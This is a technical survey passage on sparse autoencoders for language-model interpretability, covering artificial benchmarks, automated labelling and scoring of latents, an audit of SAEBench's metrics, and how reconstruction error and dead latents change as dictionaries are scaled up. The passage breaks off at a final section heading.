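Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. The artificial activations are constructed as sums of feature directions, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model, whose activations may not be such sums. This argument is reasonable if the artificial problem is otherwise no harder than the real one, but some artificial tests may be harder. By the earlier formula, √(k/d), the typical interference is about 0.45 for 20 active features in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.19 in the Gemma-2-2B example. Some of the failures that Korznikov and colleagues observed may come from this higher interference, although TopK's near-perfect score with equal frequencies shows that recovery was possible.

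The number of latents also matters. *SynthSAEBench* recommends using far fewer latents than features, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) follows this advice, training 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features. Most features then have no latent of their own, which is the condition for hedging and is probably also true of real models. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this condition in their own data by giving their autoencoders one latent per feature.

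The kinds of error carry over to language models better than the percentages do. The four-feature example predicted the pattern of absorption in Gemma-2-2B, including the "short" latent that carried part of the S direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report that their data reproduce the trade-off between precision and recall as L0 changes, and the weak link between reconstruction and the quality of latents. But a figure such as 7 per cent depends on the chosen frequencies, dimensions and number of active features, so it is not an estimate for any language model.

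Good results on artificial data are harder to transfer to real models. When Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the partly random versions scored close to the fully trained ones, as with the other designs. They conclude that TopK's better recovery was an artefact of the simplified data. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion because, as they argue themselves, these scores cannot show whether an autoencoder has found the model's features. TopK might recover more features than the other designs in a real model without scoring better on these tests.

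## How latents are labelled and how far the labels can be trusted

A newly trained dictionary gives each latent a direction but no label, so someone has to work out what the places where it fires have in common. Many dictionaries have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another test them, which they call automated interpretation. The test scores each label on whether it helps a reader tell some texts on which the latent fires from some on which it doesn't. Researchers often cite a high average score as evidence that a dictionary is interpretable, but that is a broader claim than the test measures.

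### From activating texts to a label

People wrote the first labels. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues labelled latents by reading the texts that activated them most. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater could usually form a confident, specific hypothesis about a latent, but no hypothesis about the typical neuron. This is good evidence that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, at least in the one-layer model they studied. But a person can read only a few hundred latents. That same year, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work for neurons with GPT-4, and others soon applied their method to autoencoders.

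Korznikov and colleagues labelled and scored latents in a typical way. They ran the larger model and the autoencoder over a lot of text and, for each latent they tested, kept up to 15 passages on which it fired most strongly. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, read these and wrote a short label, such as "mentions of chess". The test set had 50 passages on which the latent fired, at varying strengths, and 50 random ones on which it didn't fire. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini was given the label and the passages, but not the activations, and predicted whether the latent fired on each one. The latent's score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5. The dictionary's score was the average over 200 randomly chosen latents.

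Researchers call this task detection. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced it in 2024, together with fuzzing, in which some tokens in each passage are marked and the scoring model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Fuzzing also tests whether the label picks out the right words. In simulation, the original method of Bills and colleagues, the scoring model predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so much recent work uses detection or fuzzing.

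When a test set has unequal numbers of firing and silent passages, a model can get a high accuracy by always giving the more common answer. Balanced accuracy prevents this:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of firing passages judged firing + share of silent passages judged silent)

A model that always outputs "firing" gets 1 for the first share and 0 for the second, so it scores 0.5 however many passages of each kind there are.

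### High precision, low recall

Detection scores depend heavily on a latent's precision (the share of its firings that fit the label) and hardly at all on its recall (the share of fitting passages it fires on). Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 passages mention chess, and that a latent labelled "chess" fires on half of those and on 50 others. Its precision is about 91% and its recall is 50%. The 500 chess passages it misses are only about 0.5% of all the passages it doesn't fire on, so if the test samples non-firing passages at random, it will include few of them and the score will barely drop.

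| | Mentions chess | Does not mention chess |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 500 | 50 |
| Latent is silent | 500 | 98,950 |

The precision is 500/550, or 91 per cent, but the recall is only 50 per cent. In the detection test, about 45 of the 50 firing passages mention chess, and a careful reader of the label gets those right. The 50 silent passages are drawn from 99,450, of which only 500 mention chess, so the test includes an average of 0.25 chess passages on which the latent is silent. The expected score is (45.45 + 49.75)/100, or 0.95. If the latent fired on only 100 of the chess passages and on 10 others, the recall would fall to 10 per cent, but the expected score would still be 0.95.

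The equal split also makes the label look like a better predictor of the latent than it is. In the test, the latent fires on more than 99 per cent of the passages for which the reader answers "firing", but over all 100,000 passages, the reader would give that answer 1,000 times and be right half the time.

Labels that are too broad can score well for the same reason. Suppose a latent fires on every chess passage and no others, but its label is "board games", which also fits another 1,000 passages. Few randomly chosen silent passages are among those 1,000, so the expected score is above 0.99. The same label would score about 0.99 for a latent that fires only on passages about Go. A high score therefore doesn't show that a label distinguishes a latent from similar ones. Choosing silent passages that resemble the firing ones, such as passages about other board games, would make the test harder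 and more informative.

### Texts that should activate a latent but don't

Measuring recall requires new texts that should activate the latent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which a latent fires and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They left the latent's label out of the prompt, since an overly broad label could make a reliable latent seem unreliable. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

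They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Most latents had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

Ten passages give only a rough estimate for each latent. If all 1,347 latents fired on 80 per cent of such passages in the long run, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less by chance. Only about 0.1 would be expected to score 0.2 or less, so chance cannot explain the 23 worst cases, though it may explain some of the others.

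Poor imitations could also have caused the low scores, so Tian and colleagues had people compare passages with real activating examples without knowing where each passage came from. The passages included 62 generated ones that had failed to activate their latents. The annotators rated 79 per cent of these indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that had activated the latent. They rated one of the 62 unrelated.

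This is convincing evidence that some latents with good labels miss texts they should respond to, but the share of such latents is less certain. The researchers kept 2,061 of their initial 10,000 latents. They removed those that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the passages were cut to about 21 tokens. The results therefore apply to fairly common latents that respond to short stretches of text. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity, as with the "starts with S" latent that did not fire on "short", but this measurement does not identify the cause.

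### Weak activations and frequent latents

A label based on the strongest activations may not describe the weaker ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use the example of a latent that fires equally often on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, but more strongly on Socrates. The top 15 passages would all be about Socrates, and so would the label. The label would get a perfect score on a test that used only the strongest activations, but about 0.75 on one that included activations of all strengths, because a reader relying on the label would miss the 25 passages about Los Angeles.

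A random sample of text would not work either. Zhang and Wang point out that if the latent fires on 0.01 per cent of tokens, the sample may not mention either name, so even a wrong label would pass. Test sets need passages where the latent fires, and these should cover the full range of activation strengths.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed weak activations among the main faults of sparse autoencoders, because these activations often do not seem interpretable. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues is a mild case, since its weak activations were less specific to Arabic than its strong ones. To label a latent, Smith and colleagues give a model examples from every range of activation strength, along with some passages where the latent does not fire. They then have a model estimate how strongly the latent fires on new passages.

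Another problem with averaging label scores over latents is that a latent that fires on every tenth token counts as much as one that fires on every millionth, although someone reading the active latents on a typical token will meet the first far more often. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme dictionary. To put numbers on it, suppose activations have 2,304 entries and the dictionary has 73,728 latents. Of these, 2,304 copy the entries, with an offset that keeps the strengths positive, and fire on every token. The other 71,424 each respond to one pair of adjacent words. If the word-pair latents score 1 and the copying latents score 0.5, the average over latents is 0.98. But on a typical token, all the copying latents fire and at most about one of the others does, so the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.50.

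Checking L0 would immediately reveal the problem with this dictionary, but real dictionaries have a milder version of it. Smith and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. At every level of sparsity they examined, latents that fired more often had lower label scores. The ordinary average of the scores showed no clear relation to L0, but the average weighted by firing frequency fell as L0 rose for nearly every autoencoder design.

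Zhang and Wang weight latents by strength instead. They define the dominance of latent i on an activation as its share of the total strength:

dominance = zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

In an evaluation of hundreds of autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation strength in the median autoencoder and over 30 per cent in some. The study reports that the most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, so a dictionary could look monosemantic on average even though its most dominant latents were polysemantic. Total activation strength is an imperfect measure of importance, though, since a latent that activates strongly may have little effect on the model's output.

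Training can reduce the number of latents that fire very often. A penalty on L0 depends only on the average firing frequency, so two latents that fire on 19 and 1 per cent of tokens receive the same penalty as two that each fire on 10 per cent. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which penalises the uneven pair more. This removed most latents that fired on more than about a tenth of tokens, but made reconstruction slightly worse. They warn that the added term may just split an uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret.

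### Correct answers without the label

Some scoring tests can be passed without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their labels. The firing passages are 17 tokens long and usually have the latent's strongest activation in the middle, so the ninth token is nearly always marked in them and almost never marked in the silent passages. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 latents from GPT-2 Small, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had scored these latents on the site.

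Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code and had to infer which version of the code the site had used. If the marks in silent passages were actually in random positions, the rule's accuracy would fall to 0.880. A rule based only on the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions, and its accuracy was 0.969.

These results show that the tests have a shortcut, but not that the language models used it. The ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer in only 16 passages for each scoring model, and the models rarely followed it there. The risk that a model uses the shortcut is greater if it was trained specifically to score labels. Chen trained a small model of this kind on Neuronpedia's passages, and its score fell by 63 per cent when it was tested on ordinary text. A model with the same architecture, trained without any labels, reached 83 per cent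 of the original's score on held-out passages.

Chen removed the position cue by cutting passages from ordinary text at random points, then ran a simulation test on 49 latents. Jev, a commercial scoring model, achieved an average correlation of 0.33 when given the correct labels and 0.01 when given shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters achieved 0.19 and 0.02. The labels therefore contain information about when latents fire, though a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variance in activation strength. Shuffling the labels is an easy control that any scoring pipeline could include.

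### Untrained transformers

Even an accurate label may reveal nothing about what a language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on three kinds of untrained or randomised copies: the model before training, a copy with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, and a copy randomised in the same way but with the trained embeddings kept. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

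In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, consistent with the clear gap Bricken and colleagues had found in one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a token got a new random input vector every time it appeared, so no latent could reliably respond to a particular word. The control's scores were close to chance. This suggests that the scoring model was using the labels, since any shortcut in the placement of the marks should have raised the control's scores too.

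Random weights can preserve the structure of the text. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where the strengths z are sparse and the columns of D are directions. A random matrix W turns it into:

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the strengths are the same, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover them. A latent that fires on "Paris" in an untrained network can be correctly labelled as detecting that word, but it isn't evidence of anything the network learned. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found that the non-linear steps may even make the activations look sparser, but they do not establish which effect explains the main result.

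They did find a difference that the label scores had missed, in the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. This entropy is zero if a latent fires on only one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represented more abstract properties. In the random versions, it stayed low because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since a latent that fires on unrelated words would also have high entropy.

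Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned computations. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. A useful control would compare each trained model with a version with random weights, using both the label score and a measure of complexity.

### Random directions inside the autoencoder

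Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed while the encoder learned. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions were random and fixed, but the decoder and firing thresholds could change. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

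The label scores mentioned earlier, 0.87 for the restricted versions and 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders, came from this comparison. The restricted versions scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing, while the fully trained ones scored 0.72 on both. The probing test uses the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a text's language, from other texts. The editing test, RAVEL, changes selected latents to alter one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, the goal may be to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language.

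The figures 0.69 and 0.73 come from different restricted versions. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
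| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the fully trained autoencoder on every measure, although many of the gaps are small. Across the models, layers and designs tested, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. The frozen decoder's directions also carried some information about real activations, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance.

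The soft-frozen decoder is the hardest to interpret, because its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 is looser than it sounds. A direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore move a long way towards a feature, and its encoder is unrestricted.

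But one of these latents almost certainly cannot align fully with a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within 37 degrees of the feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which caps a latent's similarity with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction at about 0.31, had little effect on two of the tests. The probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their main point that a dictionary can do well on these tests without having the right directions.

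The label score is a poor test of decoder directions because it depends only on when latents fire. David Chanin demonstrated this in a May 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, by shuffling the decoder of a trained Gemma Scope autoencoder so that each latent had another latent's direction. The label score stayed at 0.790. The soft-frozen result therefore shows that the encoder can learn recognisable firing patterns while the decoder stays near its random start, not that random firing patterns are just as interpretable.

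The frozen encoder tests that more directly, and it did worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7. Chanin also tried an autoencoder with random weights and the same L0 as the trained one. It scored 0.694, well below 0.790 but well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Label scores therefore seem to distinguish learned from random encoders, but over a narrower range than the scale suggests.

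Shuffled or fully random weights also reduced the editing score from 0.697 to about 0.29. Korznikov's frozen versions kept much higher scores, probably because the half still being trained adapted to the frozen half. Autoencoders with random directions can therefore score high on editing, but not all autoencoders do. The test was less informative in layer 19, where every BatchTopK version, trained or restricted, scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

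Probing has a similar weakness, because the test picks the best of 73,728 latents, and some of them will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Giving the probe five latents slightly increased the trained autoencoder's advantage, to 0.85 against 0.80 for the best restricted version. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and their experiments support that reading.

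### The audit of SAEBench

Most of these tests belong to SAEBench, a collection that Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in late 2024. It is now the standard way to compare designs. Chanin's audit covers SAEBench's label score, RAVEL, two versions of the probing test and two tests that remove latents. The older probing test, sparse probing, uses 5 datasets, and the newer one, sae-probes, uses 113.

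Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as a classifier for professions trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several professions, removes the latents that matter most to one of them and checks whether that probe's accuracy falls more than the others'.

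To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If the scores have standard deviation s, the difference between two single runs has standard deviation √2 s. Because s is estimated from only five runs, a difference must exceed about 2.78 × √2 s, or 3.93s, to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
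|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Label score, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The TPP threshold is nearly as large as the score. The label score is fairly stable with 1,000 latents but less so with fewer. In Chanin's runs, its standard deviation was about 0.004 with 1,000 latents and about 0.010 with 200, the number Korznikov and colleagues used. With that much noise, chance could almost produce the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in a single run of each, although the two studies used different autoencoders.

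A test can have low noise and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also checked whether scores improved during training. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if the less trained autoencoder were better. SCR also fell for two of the four autoencoders at its usual setting of ten latents.

On artificial data with known features, a perfect autoencoder scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, the correlation between SCR scores and the recovery of true directions was −0.64. For TPP at its usual setting, the correlation was about zero. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics. An artificial version of sparse probing did much better, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 on most tasks whose features the autoencoder was wide enough to learn. The label score and RAVEL need real language, so researchers can't check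 them on artificial data.

The audit found sae-probes the most reliable test overall. The test could distinguish very different designs, such as BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, but had trouble with small variations on one design. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder three times each and computed 34 measures. Only seven showed a difference between variants that clearly exceeded the noise from training. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL and two settings of sae-probes. The label score was not among the seven, so a small improvement in that score from one training run is weak evidence for a new design.

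Even sae-probes measures only part of an autoencoder. Shuffling the decoder left its score at 0.881, because the probe uses only the latents' strengths, not their directions. RAVEL does use the directions, which is why the same shuffle cut its score by more than half. Showing that a latent's direction is meaningful, and not just its firing pattern, requires a test that changes the model's activations.

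## What larger dictionaries gain and what they cost

The claim that sparse autoencoders scale can mean three things. The first is that researchers can train them on very large models, which two research groups showed in 2024. The second is that reconstruction error falls predictably as the dictionary gets wider and training uses more compute, and the evidence for this is good within the range those groups tested. The third is that a wide enough dictionary has a latent for nearly every concept the model represents. This is unproven, and it matters most to anyone who wants to know whether a model represents a particular concept.

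### Training runs on large models

The first dictionaries were trained on small models, such as the one-layer network of Bricken and colleagues. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Each had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. The following month, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from a late layer of OpenAI's GPT-4.

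Dictionaries this wide are large networks. With m latents and d entries per activation, the encoder and decoder together have about 2md parameters. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so a dictionary with 1,048,576 latents for one layer has about 4.8 billion parameters, more than the language model itself. Gao and colleagues split their largest autoencoder into 512 shards. Only a few latents are active on any token, and code that skips the rest in the decoder can in theory cut training compute by up to a factor of six. The encoder still has to compute a dot product for every latent.

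Later releases covered more layers and models. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Gemma Scope 2 has autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes versions for the chat models and tools that span several layers. It has over a trillion parameters in total, and producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. Nearly all of that data was presumably activations, since a trillion parameters take up only 4 terabytes at four bytes each. At two bytes per entry, the activations from one layer of Gemma-2-2B take up 4.6 terabytes for every billion tokens.

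Google DeepMind believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. But the same team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders, so the release's size doesn't show that it expects scale to fix the method. Not all recent work uses wider dictionaries, either. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used 10 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, used between 512 and 131,072 on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

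### Latents that never fire

Many latents in a wide dictionary may do nothing. A latent that stops firing no longer affects the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient and it may never recover. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues used the same threshold.

| Language model | Width | Dead | Still firing |
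|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary therefore had more working latents than the widest one for Claude, at half the width. Gao and colleagues credit two changes to training. They started each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, although the two could diverge later. They also added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the part of the activation that the working latents miss. On each token, this loss uses only the dead latents with the highest values, typically 512. Its weight is typically 1/32, and it adds about 10 per cent to the compute. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 2 million latents, up to 90 per cent died without these changes.

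A low share of dead latents means that little compute was wasted on them, but the revived latents may still not represent anything. The threshold can also misclassify rare latents as dead, because a latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of that size.

### How fast the error falls

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many widths on GPT-4 until the error stopped improving. They then fitted a formula for the share of variance left unexplained, given n latents of which k are active on each token:

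unexplained share ≈ A·n⁻ᵇ + E

where A = exp(0.26 ln k − 0.50), b = 0.042 ln k + 0.017 and E = exp(−0.085 ln k − 1.32). The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second depends only on k, so no amount of width removes it. For k = 32, A is about 1.49, b is 0.16 and E is 0.20. The formula gives the following values:

| Width | Unexplained, k = 32 | Unexplained, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
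| 1.0 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their widest autoencoder to convergence and left it out of the fit.

The gains are predictable but require far more compute. Halving the first term at k = 32 takes about 71 times as many latents. The number of training tokens needed on GPT-4 grew roughly as n^0.65, and the compute per token grows roughly in proportion to n, so total compute grows roughly as n^1.65. A dictionary 71 times as wide would therefore need about 1,100 times the compute. Even this estimate is optimistic. Gao and colleagues point out that the token count cannot keep growing more slowly than the width, because each latent would eventually have almost no data to learn from. In a family of models with GPT-4's design, larger models also needed wider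 dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased.

Other studies found similar curves. Templeton and colleagues found that their training loss, which includes the sparsity penalty, fell approximately as a power of compute. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the error for vectors representing astronomy and computer science papers fell as n^−0.12 and n^−0.13, or 8 to 9 per cent per doubling of n. Researchers can therefore use small runs to plan a large one.

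But a wider dictionary can have lower error without having found more features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct any activation perfectly with one active latent if it had a latent for every possible direction. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the model. They therefore evaluated dictionaries in other ways too, mostly on GPT-2 Small. Wider dictionaries were generally better at classifying 61 known properties using a single latent for each. Removing one latent also affected the equivalent of only 10 to 14 per cent of the possible next tokens, compared with 60 per cent for removing one entry of the activation.

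Despite these gains, Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited several quality tests and found that none separated autoencoders as clearly as reconstruction error did. Lower reconstruction error is therefore the best-measured benefit of scale, but of these gains it is the weakest evidence of interpretability.

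### What the language model loses

Reconstruction error weights all parts of an activation equally, although some affect the model's output much more than others. A more direct test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the language model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.

Researchers often report the result as the share of the damage from zeroing the activation that the reconstruction avoids. By that measure, the 16-million-latent autoencoder preserved 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's performance. But zeroing a layer's activations almost destroys the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. If the model's normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12, a score of 98.2 per cent means a loss of 2.18. Language models whose losses differ by less than 0.18 can still differ greatly in ability.

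Gao and colleagues prefer to express the loss as the training compute a language model would need to reach it. With reconstructed activations, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. This is a large drop in performance from replacing the activations at one layer, and an explanation based only on these latents would leave out whatever caused the drop. The figure is an average across text and does not show which abilities the model lost.

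### Which concepts get a latent

The bias towards common concepts in the artificial data also appeared in Claude's dictionaries. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, report that Templeton and colleagues searched for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that how often a concept occurred in the data predicted whether it had a latent.

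Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) use a simple model to show how this bias affects scaling in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that features are perpendicular and that each is either absent or present at strength 1. Each occurrence of feature i adds 1 to the loss if the feature has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. A latent for a feature of frequency pᵢ therefore reduces the loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the loss is lowest when N latents cover the N most common features. If frequency falls with rank as i^−(1+α), the total loss falls as N^−α. A power law for the error could arise because each new latent covers a slightly rarer feature than the last.

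This model assumes that no latent combines several features. Peng and colleagues prove a similar result without that assumption. If activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, a dictionary too small to include all of them can still approximately recover the most common ones. The dictionary's error must be close to the best possible, it must have the right sparsity, and any two features must sometimes occur separately.

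They explain the result by imagining a person with a limited vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. A single word for "sidewalk-tree" would describe that scene briefly, but describing a tree on its own would then take a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" make descriptions shorter overall once the two occur apart often enough.

Peng and colleagues extend the theorem to hierarchies and predict that a sufficiently wide dictionary will have latents for both parent and child features. In their two embedding models, they looked for latents that matched word prefixes, places and species. Recovery at every level of all three hierarchies was best at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. Some parent features became harder to find as the dictionary widened, then easier again.

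That is more encouraging than the first-letter experiments on Gemma-2-2B, where wider dictionaries had more absorption. The two studies used different kinds of models and measures, so they do not directly conflict, but it is too early to say that wider dictionaries will fix absorption in language models.

### How wide a dictionary would have to be

The frequency rule gives a rough estimate of how many latents a dictionary needs to cover rarer concepts. If frequency falls with rank as i⁻ˢ, covering concepts r times rarer takes r^(1/s) times as many latents. Suppose a dictionary with a million latents covers every concept that occurs at least once per million tokens. Covering concepts that occur only once per billion tokens would take 1000^(1/s) times as many latents, a factor that depends heavily on s.

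| Decay s | Where the value comes from | Latents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | A simulation by Michaud and colleagues | 100 million |
| 1 | Zipf's law, a rule of thumb for word frequencies | 1 billion |
| 0.74 | Firing rates of latents in a narrow Gemma Scope dictionary | 11 billion |

For activations with 2,304 entries, a dictionary with a billion latents would need 4.6 trillion parameters. Both the starting point and s are uncertain, so the true figure could be well outside this range. But at any of these values, dictionaries like those built in 2024 would miss many rare concepts.

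Even a wide enough dictionary could learn little about a concept that occurs once per billion tokens, because the concept would appear only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens of the GPT-4 run. Changing the training text takes much less compute than widening the dictionary. If someone already knows which concept to look for and collects text in which it is 1,000 times more common, the million-latent dictionary could learn it under the same assumptions. If an ordinary dictionary has no latent for a rare concept, that is not good evidence that the model does not represent it.

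### The error that width does not remove

The constant E in the formula for GPT-4 suggests that missing features are not the only source of reconstruction error, because a wide enough dictionary would eliminate the error they cause. Some researchers call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter".

Engels and colleagues tried to separate the error's components by using a linear map to predict the error from the original activation. Suppose, for example, that an activation is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular directions, and the dictionary has no latent for d₂. The error is z₂d₂, and a linear map can compute it exactly by keeping only the part of the activation along d₂. Now suppose the dictionary has both directions, but the latent for d₁ stays at zero when z₁ is below 1/2. If z₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the error grows with z₁ up to 1/2 and then drops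 to zero. The best linear map predicts only a fifth of that error's variance. Missing features should therefore leave mostly linear error, while faults in the encoder should leave a large non-linear part.

They ran the test on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders and about 247,000 activations, keeping 97,000 for testing. The linear map predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. The map did more than correct for shrinkage. Its accuracy fell as dictionaries got wider, as one would expect if wider dictionaries capture features that narrower ones miss.

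The non-linear part's share of the activation's variance, by contrast, stayed roughly constant across widths at a given L0 in the middle layers of the two Gemma models, though it fell when more latents were active. In other layers it also fell somewhat with width, but there were fewer autoencoders to compare. When Engels and colleagues extended the trend for the middle layer of the 9B model, some linear error remained even at very large widths, in addition to the constant non-linear part. Like the table for GPT-4, this extrapolation goes well beyond the dictionaries that anyone had trained.

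The non-linear part of the error affects the language model's predictions. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. To see what each part contained, the researchers trained a new autoencoder on it. The autoencoder for the non-linear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated label test. These differences are in the predicted direction, but small and from a single original autoencoder. The lack of change with width is better evidence that the two parts have different causes.

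A better encoder did not help much either. The researchers kept the decoder directions and searched for their best strengths for each activation. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left its non-linear part almost unchanged. Wider dictionaries also mostly failed on the same tokens as narrower ones, so errors may be spread unevenly over the text, which matters to anyone using an autoencoder to monitor a model.

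### Whether curves absorb the new latents

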